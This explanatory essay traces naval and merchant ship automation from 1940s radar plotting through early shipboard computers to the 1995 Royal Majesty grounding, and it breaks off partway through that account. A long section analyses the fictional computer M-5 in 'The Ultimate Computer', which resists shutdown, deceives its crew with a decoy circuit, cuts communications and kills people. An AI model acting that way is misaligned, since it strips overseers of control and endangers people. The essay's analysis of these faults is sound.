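# Could a computer take over a ship from its officers? The 1960s question and what has been learned since

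## What ship's officers decide, and how much of it a machine can be given

A few officers run a ship at sea. They fix its position, steer it, keep it clear of other vessels and, in a warship, decide what to fire at and how to fight. In the 1960s navies began to install digital computers in warships and shipping lines began to automate merchant vessels, and both had to settle how much of the officers' work a machine could take over. A 1968 episode of *Star Trek* dramatized the question by putting a computer, the M-5, in charge of a starship. Whether a computer can do the work is a separate question from whether anyone should trust its decisions when lives depend on them, and the answers to both differ from one part of the work to the next.

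### An ordinary hour on the bridge

One watch officer at a time has charge of the ship's safe movement, acting for the captain (the "master" in merchant shipping) for a set period before handing over to the next. Under the 2010 text of the international code for this work, *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the watch officer is "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation and for obeying the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

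The officer spends most of the hour checking the ship's course, position and speed against the planned route, watching the radar in poor visibility or heavy traffic, and making sure the automatic pilot is holding the right heading. The officer also tests the automatic pilot by hand and works out the compass error at least once a watch. Somebody keeps a lookout by eye and ear throughout, and the bridge must never be unattended.

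The captain may well be asleep, so the officer also has to know when to call for help, and the code lists ten occasions for doing so. A machine could use an instrument or a clock to check for some of them, such as fog, an engine breakdown, or a navigation mark that has not appeared by the expected time. Others depend on the officer's own unease, such as traffic that is "causing concern" and, last on the list, any other emergency "or if in any doubt". Even after calling the captain, the officer must act without waiting if the ship needs immediate action.

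### The combat information center before computers

On a warship, the combat information center (CIC) matters as much as the bridge. Sailors there plot the ship's contacts, identify them and help assign weapons to them. A contact is anything the ship's sensors detect that may be another ship, an aircraft, a submarine or a missile. A track is the record the sailors keep of one contact's position, course, speed and identity.

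The United States Fleet's *CIC Manual* of July 1945 describes the work of a ship's combat information center (CIC). The CIC has its own watch officer, separate from the one on the bridge. In quiet periods, this officer keeps the radar operators searching all round the horizon. The operators are to rotate at least every half hour to spare their eyes. The CIC watch officer reports every new contact to the captain, even a doubtful one. The team also fixes the ship's position from radar ranges and recommends courses to the bridge, which normally remains responsible for the ship's safety.

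The retired US Navy captain David Boslaugh, in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, explains how such a team plotted radar contacts by hand. An operator read a blip's bearing and range from the radar scope and called them out. A plotter marked the position, added new marks on later sweeps, and worked out the contact's course and speed from the distance and time between marks. Someone pencilled the results beside the track, with a number, the altitude if known, and whether the contact was friendly, hostile or unknown. Other sailors in radio headsets copied all this in yellow grease pencil onto a large sheet of clear plastic, lit from its edges so that the tracks glowed in the dark compartment. They stood behind the sheet and wrote in mirror image so that the officers in front could read it. No single ship could follow a mass air attack, so each ship tracked one wedge of the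 sky and passed its contacts' positions to the others by voice radio.

The ship's own motion makes it harder to work out another vessel's course and speed from radar. The scope shows only relative motion, which the naval training text *Relative Motion* likens to crossing a busy street. For example, a ship is steering due north at 15 knots. A contact lies 8 nautical miles due east, and six minutes later it lies 6 miles due east. Relative to the ship, it has moved 2 miles west in a tenth of an hour, which is 20 knots. Adding the ship's own 15 knots north gives the contact a true speed of √(20² + 15²) = 25 knots, on a course of about 307 degrees. Its bearing has stayed the same while its range has shrunk, so if neither vessel turns, they will collide in another 18 minutes.

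Officers solved this by drawing pencil lines on a maneuvering board, a printed sheet with a compass rose and range rings. Boslaugh, who spent many hours at it as a CIC watch officer, remembers eventually doing it "with no conscious thought".

During an attack the same team works faster and has more to decide. The evaluator, an experienced tactician, advises the captain on what the contacts mean. A weapons officer picks the hostile track that looks most dangerous, checks that no other ship or fighter is already engaging it, and chooses a gun, a missile or an aircraft to meet it. A gunnery liaison officer passes the target to the fire-control radars, while a fighter director guides pilots towards the raid. A captain on the bridge gets much of this information in words. The United States Fleet's manual says it is difficult to convey the picture to someone in another room that way, and recommends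 drills, agreed phrases and repeater displays on the bridge.

Officers have three jobs, which overlap in practice but raise different problems for a machine. Navigating means knowing where the ship is and getting it safely to where it should be. Handling contacts means finding out what else is out there, what it is doing, and whether to avoid it, ignore it or engage it. Planning a fight means choosing where to put ships and aircraft, what to attack or protect, and what losses to accept. A merchant watch officer navigates all day and also identifies contacts and decides whether to avoid them, but only a warship's officers decide whether to engage contacts and plan fights.

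### Calculation and judgement

Some of this work is calculation, where a rule gives the answer once the officer has the inputs. Finding the course and speed of the contact above is a clear example, since any two competent plotters with the same marks will get the same result. Other work is judgement, where the officer must also decide which rule applies, or what matters.

The US Navy drew much the same distinction before computers were a concern. Its textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* divides the "evaluation" of information in a ship's combat information center (CIC) into two levels. The lower level consists of routine calculations of time, speed, distance and relative movement. The upper level combines those results with everything else the team knows to reach a conclusion or decision. A single order can require both, as when the CIC team has to work out the most advantageous position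 against an enemy and the course and speed to reach it. Choosing the position takes judgement, but the course and speed can then be found by routine calculation.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed a list that gave deductive reasoning and quick responses to machines, and inductive reasoning, improvisation and judgement to people. The engineer Thomas Sheridan reprints the list in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* and calls it obviously out of date, because sensors and computers now do better than people in several of the categories Fitts gave them. Attempts to agree on a replacement have made little progress, perhaps because the machines keep improving.

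An example shows where this distinction holds and where it fails. Suppose a merchant ship must cover 150 miles in ten hours to catch the tide at its next port, an average of 15 knots. Its top speed is 18 knots. The lookout sights a lifeboat. Ignoring the extra distance, if the ship stops for an hour and a half, it must then average 17.6 knots and can still catch the tide. If it stops for two hours, it would need to average 18.75 knots, so it misses the tide.

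A computer can calculate how to reach port in time for the tide and how to avoid a lifeboat in its path, but those calculations don't determine whether catching the tide matters more than helping the people in the lifeboat. If the computer is given the objective of arriving on time and a rule to keep clear of obstacles, it will do both calculations correctly, steer round the lifeboat and carry on.

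The obvious reply is that rescue is a rule too. The law of the sea obliges a captain to help people in distress if the ship can do so without serious danger to itself. Under the watchkeeping code, one purpose of a lookout is to spot shipwrecked people, and the captain may suspend the crew's rest hours to give assistance. A computer programmed to put rescue before schedule would stop for the lifeboat.

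That reply is correct but incomplete. The boat may be empty, torn loose in last week's storm. Another ship may be closer, or the sea may be too rough to come alongside. In wartime a stationary ship is an easy target for a submarine. A programmer can write rules for these cases too, provided somebody has thought of them beforehand and the computer can recognise them. So the line between calculation and judgement is real, but it moves each time people manage to write down more of what officers know. Each new rule also shifts some of the deciding from the officer on the spot to whoever wrote the rule ashore.

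### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation here means letting a machine make a choice that an officer would otherwise make, whether or not the officer can overrule it. How much the officer delegates depends on what happens if the officer does nothing.

At the first degree of automation, the machine only calculates a number, and the officer does the rest. At the second, it recommends an action, but a person must decide whether to take it. At the third, it announces what it is about to do and does it unless someone stops it first. At the fourth, it acts alone, and a person can only correct it afterwards or switch it off.

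*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out a finer scale of ten levels, which later writers usually condense. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, at 4 it suggests one, and at 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always reports to the person, at 8 it reports only if asked, and at 9 only if its program selects the event for a report. At level 10 the computer decides everything and the person has no part.

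| Degree | If the officer does nothing | An everyday function | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine calculates | Nothing happens | A radar set works out a contact's course and speed | 1, roughly |
| The machine recommends | Nothing happens | A weather-routing program proposes a track across an ocean | 2 to 5 |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The action goes ahead | An engine protection system sounds a warning, then slows the engine unless the bridge cancels | 6 |
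| The machine acts alone | The action has already happened | An automatic pilot moves the rudder to hold a heading | 7 to 10 |

The two scales match only roughly at the lowest levels. The ten levels describe who chooses, so they don't properly cover a machine that only does calculations, however much labour it saves. At the highest levels the ten-level scale is clearly better, because it distinguishes a machine that reports each action from one that reports nothing, and the two leave a supervisor in very different positions.

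Sheridan later explained that he and Verplank meant the scale to counter the tendency at the time to speak of a system as either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, but the original report was never meant to do that.

A level of automation also describes only one decision, and running a ship involves thousands. The automatic pilot, for example, adjusts the rudder by itself many times a minute, but the officer sets the heading. Even this narrow task needs supervision. The watchkeeping code warns that it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop under automatic steering to the point where an officer without assistance has to break off the lookout to take emergency action.

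Machines at sea could reach the first two steps without digital computers. The US Navy's guided-missile ships of the 1950s carried analog computers, which represent quantities as voltages or as the rotation of shafts and gears. Boslaugh describes weapons direction systems that followed about eight targets at once, calculated their speeds and predicted their positions. A person still chose the target and gave the order to fire, but once a fire-control radar had locked on, another computer showed the weapons officers when the target would come within range and "a recommended time to fire".

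People also stayed in the CIC after digital computers arrived. In *Division Officer Training*, a Navy text for a CIC that already has computers, a supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information in the system, and a sailor still keeps a navigation plot whenever the ship is under way or at anchor.

### Why the question arose in the 1960s

Jet aircraft had overwhelmed the manual plotting system. In 1948 the Royal Navy sent fast jets against its own task forces in exercises, and Boslaugh reports that the plotting teams could cope with about 12 raids at once. Above 20 the organisation broke down, however experienced the sailors were and however many worked together. This suggests that the trouble came more from passing so many positions by voice from one person to the next than from any lack of skill. An aircraft at 500 knots covers over eight miles in a minute, so on a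 plot with one mark a minute, each position was badly out of date by the time it was marked.

The US Navy got similar results in exercises in 1950. Its ships failed to record a quarter of the attackers, and assigned guns or fighters to only about three quarters of the rest. Even if every assigned weapon had scored a kill, about 44 per cent of the attackers would have got through without being fired at. These failures are unusually well measured because the organisers could compare the attack plans with the ships' records. Missiles launched from aircraft at a distance threatened to make matters worse.

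Shipping lines had a plainer motive, the cost of crews. A merchant ship that needs fewer people on watch costs less to run.

Neither motive would have mattered much without a computer that worked at sea. The Royal Canadian Navy had made an early attempt, in a system for sharing radar and sonar contacts between convoy escorts. Each of the system's computers used 3,800 vacuum tubes, and in trials in 1953 the equipment nearly filled the after half of a small minesweeper and overheated. The system worked, but Canada could not afford to continue it. Transistors then made smaller and more reliable machines possible. According to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*, the engineer Seymour Cray produced the first computer design for the US Navy's version, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1957, and by October 1961 the Navy was testing the system aboard an aircraft carrier and two frigates.

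## The 1968 thought experiment: a computer commands the starship Enterprise

On 8 March 1968 the American network NBC broadcast "The Ultimate Computer", the *Star Trek* episode in which M-5 takes over the starship Enterprise from its captain, James Kirk. The US Navy's real Enterprise, an aircraft carrier, already had the Naval Tactical Data System on board, but the writers went much further by giving M-5 control of navigation, contacts and combat all at once, with authority to act without asking. Nobody in 1968 could have tested such a machine at sea. Imagining one in a story can expose a gap in an argument for or against it, but can't show how often real machines would fail.

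### The trials of M-5

M-5's designer, Dr Richard Daystrom, became famous young for the computers that already run the Enterprise. M-5 is his fifth attempt at a successor, and he admits the first four did not entirely work. Starfleet, the service that owns the ship, cuts the crew to twenty for the trial. Commodore Robert Wesley, who will lead the opposing ships, tells Kirk he only has to sit back and let the machine do the work, as *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) recounts.

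The trial begins with navigation. M-5 takes the ship to the planet Alpha Carinae II and puts it into a standard orbit without trouble. It then recommends a landing party. Kirk would take the chief geologist, Rawlins, but M-5 picks a junior one, Ensign Carstairs, and leaves out both Kirk and the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, as "non-essential personnel". According to the fan reference site Trekipedia, Carstairs had served on merchant freighters in the area and had once surveyed the planet for a mining company. That was a good reason to choose him, and Kirk had missed it. Kirk may have had a good reason too, since a chief geologist is presumably the better geologist, but the plot moves on before anyone lands, so nobody finds out who chose better.

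Meanwhile the chief engineer, Montgomery Scott, notices that power and life support have gone off on two decks. M-5 has switched them off, and Daystrom explains that the decks are empty. M-5 is also drawing more and more power for itself, and Daystrom's only explanation is that it needs more.

Two starships, the Excalibur and the Lexington, then arrive for an unannounced drill. Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* describes M-5 answering Wesley's call before the communications officer can and sounding the alarm before Kirk can. The helmsman and navigator only describe the battle while M-5 fights it. M-5 beats both ships, the clearest case of it doing something better than the crew. Reactor and Sixties City's *Star Trek Episodes* both attribute the victory to faster reactions, and neither mentions clever tactics. Wesley sends his compliments to M-5 and jokingly sends his regards to "Captain Dunsel".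 Spock, the science officer, has to explain to McCoy that "dunsel" is a term used at Starfleet's academy for a part that serves no useful purpose.

The Enterprise next encounters the Woden, an automated ore freighter that has no crew, cannot threaten anyone and is not part of a drill. M-5 changes course to intercept the freighter and destroys it with torpedoes. Kirk, Scott and the helmsman all try to take back control and fail. When Kirk approaches the machine to switch it off, a force field knocks him back.

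The crew try twice more to regain control. When Ensign Harper goes to cut the power supply, M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines with a beam that kills him. Daystrom says Harper got in the way. Spock and Scott then work on bypassing M-5 at a relay between the machine and the bridge, but find that it has already rerouted the controls and kept the old circuit live as a decoy. Daystrom now reveals that he impressed human "engrams", the recorded patterns of a mind, on M-5's circuits, and the mind turns out to be his own.

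Four starships arrive for the scheduled war game. M-5 opens fire on them at full power, and Kirk cannot warn them because it has blocked all communication. Fifty-three people die aboard the Lexington, and soon everyone on the Excalibur is dead. Wesley knows that M-5 controls the Enterprise but blames Kirk anyway. He asks Starfleet for permission to destroy the ship, and Starfleet grants it.

Daystrom tries to talk M-5 out of the attack, but it replies that it was defending itself, and he breaks down. Kirk succeeds after Spock, according to TV Tropes, advises him to treat M-5 as a person rather than a computer. M-5 agrees that murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Kirk has it scan the Excalibur, where it finds no life, and tells it that this was murder. M-5 accepts that the penalty for murder is death and shuts itself down. This drops the Enterprise's shields as Wesley's ships close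 in. Kirk leaves the shields down, gambling that Wesley won't fire on a ship that has stopped defending itself, and Wesley calls off the attack.

Kirk's argument could work only on a machine that already accepted its premises, and one of them, that murder carries the death penalty, is doubtful even within the story. The fan encyclopedia entry *The Ultimate Computer* points out that in an earlier episode Starfleet's general orders reserve the death penalty for a single, different offence. M-5 may therefore have been applying Daystrom's idea of the law. Its last decision was also a bad one. If it wanted to stop killing people, it could have ceased fire, restored the radio and handed back the controls. Instead it left the people aboard the Enterprise defenceless against a squadron authorised to destroy them.

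### What the inventor and the officers argue

Daystrom says that if M-5 can run a starship, machines can take the risks that men now take, nobody need die in space, and people can go on to better things. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2015), a review of the episode, observes that the series had been killing off minor crew members all season and has no answer to him. The characters don't have one either. A fair judgment of his case would require comparing deaths under M-5 with deaths on the same missions under human captains, and the script supplies only half of that comparison. His other argument is weaker. When McCoy wants the machine off, Daystrom says that nobody shuts off a child for making a mistake. But M-5 could learn from its mistakes in a drill, where they would harm no one, so the need to learn is a poor reason to leave it in charge of live weapons after it has killed someone.

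Kirk officially objects that M-5 can only process the information it gets and cannot make value judgements. In private, he wonders aloud to McCoy whether he is just afraid of losing his job to a computer. Daystrom has already accused Kirk of minding the loss of a captain's "prestige and ceremony".

The accusation probably has some truth in it at first, because Kirk objects before M-5 has done anything wrong. After the mock battle, he concedes that such a machine might be practical. Once M-5 has destroyed the Woden, his motives hardly matter, because he can fear for his job and still be right that a machine that attacks harmless freighters should be turned off. But Kirk expected M-5 to fail because it lacked something human, and according to the script it fails because of the human mind Daystrom put into it.

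McCoy talks less about the machine than about the people around it. He tells Kirk that everyone is sorry for the other man who loses his job to a machine, but it's different when the job is your own. He also complains that M-5 has no off switch. At the end he attributes Wesley's mercy to compassion, which he says no machine ever had. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* says McCoy decisively wins his long-running dispute with Spock over illogical humans and rational computers. That seems generous, since M-5 is hardly a purely rational computer. It runs on a copy of a man's mind and shuts down out of something very like remorse.

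Spock's argument is the most interesting because he makes it just after M-5 has won the mock battle and before it has hurt anyone, so it doesn't depend on M-5 breaking down. He tells Kirk that computers make excellent servants but that he has no wish to serve under one, and that a starship runs on loyalty to one man. His point is that people work and take risks for a captain in a way they wouldn't for a machine, which may well be true of a ship with hundreds of people aboard. The argument matters less with a crew of twenty, and it doesn't apply to the Woden, which has nobody aboard and which no one in the story thinks needs a captain. Daystrom could accept everything Spock says about loyalty and reply that the crew should stay at home, which is more or less what he proposes.

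Wesley judges M-5 by its results. He congratulates the machine when it wins and asks permission to destroy the ship when it kills, but he doesn't ask in either case why M-5 acted as it did.

### From a mathematician's script to Kirk's job

Laurence N. Wolfe, a mathematician and fan of the series, wrote the original script because computers fascinated him, and he submitted it unsolicited. The producer, John Meredyth Lucas, bought it because he could make it quickly and cheaply on the existing sets, and he directed it himself. The Online Archive of California's *Finding aid for the Gene Roddenberry Star Trek Television Series Collection* lists an annotated 68-page teleplay by Wolfe from 9 November 1967, along with letters and memos from 13 October to 13 December.

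James Doohan, who played Scott and voiced M-5, thought the idea excellent but said Wolfe had become so taken with the computer and its inventor that the script "did not feature our regular characters at all", as Heavy quotes him. The writer and story editor D. C. Fontana rebuilt the story around Kirk's fear of being replaced. She had very little time, since her first draft is dated 1 to 4 December and filming began on the 7th. The script listed in Cal State Fullerton's *Wolfe, Laurence N* is dated 5 to 11 December, so the pages were still changing after filming began.

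In one popular account, the novelist Ray Bradbury passed Wolfe's script to Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*. The finding aid's entry for the episode lists correspondence involving Wolfe, Fontana, Roddenberry and two others, but not Bradbury. This is only weak evidence against the account, because Bradbury might have handed over the script in person without writing a letter.

Later writers have mostly taken the episode as a story about jobs. The m0vie blog connects it with the American alarm over automation that took off in 1962, when a widely quoted pamphlet by Donald Michael predicted that within twenty years computers would do all the work and only their technicians would have jobs. *Star Trek (1966-69)* finds the same worry in the 1957 film *Desk Set*. In February 2026, Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *"The Ultimate Computer" went online 58 years ago* called the episode still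 relevant and opened with the factory machines that were threatening workers in 1968.

The rewrite also affected the argument. According to Eruditorum Press' *Die Maschinenmensch*, Fontana found Wolfe's version unworkable. The m0vie blog still sees traces of it in the second half, where the computer runs amok, and sees her influence mostly in the reflective first half. The first half raises the hard question of whether a machine that does the job well should replace a captain, but the question no longer arises in the second half because M-5 has stopped doing the job well.

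### Taking the faults away one at a time

M-5 has four faults. It treats an exercise as a real attack, carries a copy of an unstable man's mind, defends its own power supply, and cuts the ship's communications. A real machine might have none of these faults, so it is useful to consider which deaths would still happen if each were removed in turn.

If Kirk had a working radio, he would warn Wesley, and the four starships would stay out of range or at least raise their shields. This would prevent most of the deaths, and Wesley would not believe that Kirk was the attacker. M-5 would still destroy the Woden and kill Harper, however. The radio would help other people stay out of M-5's way, but it would not make M-5 any safer to have in command.

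If M-5 could always tell a drill from an attack, the crews of the Lexington and the Excalibur would live. But M-5 would still destroy the Woden, which was not part of any exercise, and Harper would still die trying to cut the power. The fault is therefore wider than mistaking drills for attacks, since M-5 attacks ships that are no threat to it.

M-5 may not have been confused. It handled the first drill properly, and *Episode Review of Star Trek* describes it answering Wesley's signal for the second as if it knows the situation is a game, then attacking at full power. According to Memory Alpha, another fan encyclopedia, an instinct for self-preservation had become dominant. If that is right, M-5 could have known it was in an exercise and fired anyway, and a clearer signal from Wesley would not have stopped the attack.

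Removing Daystrom's mind from M-5 might not stop it from defending itself, though it looks like a more thorough cure. Spock traces the machine's self-preservation to the engrams, and *Star Trek (1966-69)* likewise points to the inventor's unstable emotional profile. But M-5 also tells Kirk that it must survive so that it can protect people, and that reason requires no emotion. A calm machine with the same objective could work out that it can't protect anyone while it is switched off, and resist being switched off for that reason. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Removing Daystrom's mind would also remove the guilt and the beliefs Kirk appeals to when he stops M-5, so a version without them might behave better for longer and then be harder to stop.

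Of the four changes, removing M-5's protected power supply would make the biggest difference. Kirk thought he could veto the machine's actions, but the protected supply left him unable to stop it. With an ordinary off switch, he would have shut M-5 down after the attack on the Woden, when he tries to in the story, and the only loss would have been one unmanned freighter. None of the other three changes is certain to save everybody. Much of the episode's force as an argument against delegation therefore comes from one design decision, which Daystrom could have made differently without giving up anything he wanted from the machine.

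Even so, the switch works this well only because M-5 happens to attack the Woden, a ship with no crew, before the scheduled war game. Until that attack, Kirk has little reason to switch M-5 off. He has seen only some dark, empty decks and a rising demand for power, and the inventor has an explanation for each. If the war game had come first, M-5 would have fired its first shots at ships with crews aboard, before anyone could reach the switch. It had already sounded an alarm faster than Kirk could. M-5 is valuable in battle because it reacts faster than people do, so a person watching it will often be too late to stop its first mistake.

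Without the four faults, the plot no longer supports a general case against delegation, since it gives no reason to stop M-5 from steering the ship or recommending a landing party. There is still a narrower case against letting it decide when to fire. M-5 had passed every test Starfleet set it, but the mock battle tested only how well it fought once a fight had begun. Nobody had tested whether it would leave a harmless contact alone. The trial would have been just as inadequate for a machine with a reliable off switch and none of Daystrom's mental patterns.

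Kirk's point about value judgements still has some force, though the best example is Wesley's decision to hold fire. The Enterprise has killed hundreds of people, and Wesley has permission to destroy it. Its shields are down, which could mean surrender or a trap, and M-5 has already tricked its own crew with a decoy. By holding fire, Wesley risks his remaining ships to spare people who may be innocent. As with the lifeboat, a programmer could write a rule for this, but somebody would first have to decide how much risk the other crews should run. Wesley might also have been wrong. He had already misjudged the situation once when he blamed Kirk, and if M-5 had still been fighting, he could have lost another crew.

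### Two stories without a runaway machine

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the public credits a giant computer, Multivac, with victory over an alien enemy. Three men who worked with it confess to one another that they interfered with it or ignored it. The chief programmer didn't trust the reports coming in from the war, so he altered the data he fed to the machine. The man who interpreted its results knew it was running badly, so he altered the results. The director who gave the orders trusted neither of them, so he decided by tossing a coin. Multivac had decided nothing, although everybody believed it had been put in charge of the war. The crew in the M-5 story at least know what is making the decisions. Finding out whether a computer made a choice requires checking what went into it, what came out, and whether the person in charge acted on the output.

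*Star Trek* had already imagined war computers that work properly in "A Taste of Armageddon", broadcast on 23 February 1967. Two neighbouring planets have fought for centuries without firing a weapon. Their computers calculate where each attack would have landed and who would have died, and the people listed as dead report to be killed. The computers do what both governments agreed they should, without mistaking anyone for an enemy or inheriting a designer's madness. In the story, the problem is the agreement itself, because a war that leaves the cities standing gives neither side much reason to end it. Kirk destroys the computers on one planet, leaving its leaders to choose between a real war and negotiation, and they agree to negotiate.

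## Navigation: fixing the position, steering and running the engines

M-5's trial began with navigation, which was also automated early on real ships because so much of it is arithmetic. By 1960 a merchant ship could hold its heading automatically in the open sea, but an officer still marked the position on a paper chart and an engineer below worked the engine controls.

### Working out where the ship is

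Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position by starting from a known position and adding up the ship's movement since then. The gyrocompass supplies the heading, and an instrument called the log supplies the speed. The distance moved north is speed × time × cos(course), and the distance east is speed × time × sin(course). A ship that steers 336 degrees at 14.1 knots for an hour moves 12.9 nautical miles north and 5.7 miles west. A machine can repeat this calculation all day, and warships in the Second World War already had mechanical plotters that did so.

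Dead reckoning leaves out whatever the instruments don't measure. Suppose wind and current push a ship sideways at half a knot while its log measures only forward speed. After 34 hours the ship is 0.5 × 34 = 17 nautical miles from its dead reckoning position. At 19 knots, this drift puts the ship's real track only about a degree and a half off its heading. Nobody would notice that by looking at the sea, and the track plotted on the chart would show no sign of it.

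To find the error, the officer needs a fix, a position found independently of the calculation. Officers took fixes from the sun and stars, from landmarks and, near some coasts, from Loran or Decca, which used radio signals from stations ashore.

Both halves of the method improved in the 1960s. In inertial navigation, sensors inside the ship measure every acceleration, and a computer adds these up to get the velocity and then the position. This picks up a sideways push that a log would miss, and it needs no outside signal, so it suited the missile submarines that began to patrol in 1960. But small sensor errors also add up, so an inertial system still needs an occasional fix. The US Navy built the Transit satellites to provide these fixes. A receiver measured how the frequency of a satellite's signal changed as the satellite passed overhead, and a computer worked out where the ship must be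 to receive that pattern. Merchant ships could use Transit from 1967.

### Steering

An autopilot repeatedly compares the ship's actual heading with the ordered one and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. An autopilot that applies two degrees of rudder for each degree of error will put on six degrees of starboard rudder when the ordered heading is 090 degrees and the ship is heading 087.

A ship is heavy and keeps swinging after the rudder returns to the middle, so this simple rule would carry it past 090 and then back again. Better autopilots therefore add up three terms:

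rudder angle = a × error + b × (rate at which the error is changing) + c × (error accumulated over time)

The rate term reduces the rudder angle as the ship swings back towards its course. The accumulated term adds a small, steady rudder angle to counter a wind that keeps pushing the bow one way. Maritime Reporter's *Nordata Inc. To Manufacture And Market In U.S* (1971) describes a Norwegian autopilot, DataPilot, that combined these three terms with a separate calculation of the rudder angle needed to balance the steady forces of wind and sea.

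All this keeps the ship on its heading, but not necessarily on its planned track. A ship can hold a heading of 090 degrees exactly and still drift miles to the south. To steer along a track, the autopilot also needs the ship's position, and it will steer by that position even if it is wrong.

### Engine control and the first merchant ship computers

On older ships, an officer on the bridge signalled engine orders and an engineer carried them out. The Japanese cargo ship Kinkasan Maru, built in 1961, had a console on the bridge that operated the main engine directly, and a control room below from which engineers could monitor the machinery. MarineLink reports that the ship's owner and a Japanese society of naval architects call it the world's first automated ship, though the owner has an interest in that claim. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation Bitter Pill* (1967), the first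 American merchant ship with bridge control of its engines, the Mormacargo, sailed on 29 July 1964. By then, the Danish tanker Selma Dan had been running since April with nobody on watch in the engine room and an alarm to call the engineers.

These ships ran without a central computer. Clayton (1963), in *A Practical Approach to Ship Automation*, proposed one that would handle navigation, collision avoidance, stability and engine monitoring, with analog computers as a backup. Only one item, a course computer, had reached the hardware stage at the time.

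By the end of the decade some merchant ships had much of what Clayton described. The Norwegian company Norcontrol tested its systems aboard the cargo liner Taimyr, using a NORD-1 computer developed in 1967. The navigation program calculated a great-circle course, the shortest path over the earth's surface, and updated the ship's position by dead reckoning from the log and gyrocompass. A more advanced version was meant to take fixes from Decca, satellites or another radio system. The IT History Society says Taimyr's computer ran for more than a year between failures, which was remarkable for the time, though the figure comes from a single machine.

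The Swedish tanker Sea Sovereign, which left its shipyard on 21 October 1969 to load about 200,000 tonnes of crude oil, is better documented. In *Fifty Years Since the First Computer at Sea*, Johansson (2019) recalls working on the project as an engineer for the shipping line and is frank about what failed. The title is inaccurate because warships had carried digital computers since 1961, and Taimyr may have been the first merchant ship to carry one.

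The computer's 48 kilobytes of memory were too little for everything the engineers had planned, so they wrote separate programs for navigation, engines and cargo and loaded them from punched paper tape. A satellite receiver gave an accurate position every 90 minutes at best, and the computer filled the gaps by dead reckoning. With the half-knot drift of the earlier example, the error would reach only three quarters of a mile in 90 minutes, and the next fix would remove it.

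The autopilot used a sensitive gyro to catch small deviations early, because tankers above about 100,000 tonnes tended to wander and ordinary autopilots worked the rudder too hard to hold them straight. The computer also ran the engines for several days with the engine room unattended. It did much worse at predicting where a given rudder movement would take the ship in shallow water, because it had too little memory and was too slow. Automatic cargo handling was also disappointing, because the computer couldn't get reliable readings of whether the valves were open.

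### What owners hoped to save, and what the unions answered

The U.S. Naval Institute's article compares the Mormacargo, which had a crew of 35, with a similar conventional ship that carried 49. The smaller crew saved about $11,660 a month in wages and benefits, or nearly $3.5 million over a 25-year life, plus $250,000 in food. Each ship cost about $10.3 million, so the article concludes that the savings from three automated ships would pay for a fourth. That would take more than two decades, even ignoring interest. According to the article, ships with planned further improvements could sail with crews as small as 17.

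Little of this saving came from replacing an officer's decisions. The biggest changes were in the engine room, where one engineer could now watch the dials. On deck, zinc coatings reduced painting, and powered hatches and mooring winches replaced manual work. A spokesman for the deck officers' union, the Masters, Mates and Pilots, said that little in 200 years had changed the basic nature of the deck officer's craft, and that putting radar or engine controls on the bridge was not automation. The union had an obvious interest in saying so, but on the evidence of these ships it was largely right, because an officer who works the throttle directly still decides how fast to go.

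Other unions were readier to bargain. The president of the National Maritime Union offered to cooperate on wages and crew sizes if owners and the government did too. A vice president of the Seafarers' International Union warned that using automation only to raise profits and cut jobs would be self-defeating. But Time's *Hard Astern* reports that a strike during Lyndon Johnson's presidency idled nearly 200 American ships, and that the settlement left crew sizes and automation to a five-man panel. According to the National Academies, unions had negotiated crews that were typically up to twice the size the Coast Guard required.

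The number of unlicensed seamen (those below officer rank) in the American industry fell from 65,000 in 1959 to 20,000 in September 1974, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Our Merchant Mariners and Their Unions* (1975). In the 1967 article's forecast, automation would remove about 182 jobs a year, 14 on each of 13 new ships. Even fifteen years at that rate would account for only about 2,700 of the 45,000 lost jobs. The American fleet was also shrinking fast, which probably explains much more of the fall.

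### The Royal Majesty, 1995

By the 1990s cruise ships had satellite receivers and autopilots that steered along a programmed track. On 10 June 1995 one such ship, the Royal Majesty, was returning from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the error almost to the start of the voyage.

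The ship left its berth just after noon on 9 June. At 12.52 an automatic recorder began to print impossible courses, which the cruise line later said showed that the GPS receiver had lost its satellites. The receiver recovered only once, for about three minutes shortly after one o'clock. Investigators found that the antenna cable had disconnected. It ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where anyone could have tripped over it.

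Without satellite signals, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning. It chirped for one second, then showed two small abbreviations on its display, "SOL" and "DR". The officers knew what these meant but testified that they never saw them. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The ship grounded about 33.5 hours after the first sign of trouble, so an error of 17 miles means an average drift of about half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knot, which would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides.

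The autopilot had a safeguard that should have caught the error. It estimated the ship's position from heading and speed, a method called dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, so the two positions agreed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the two manufacturers had read the industry standard differently. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions, so the autopilot accepted the dead reckoning as a satellite fix.

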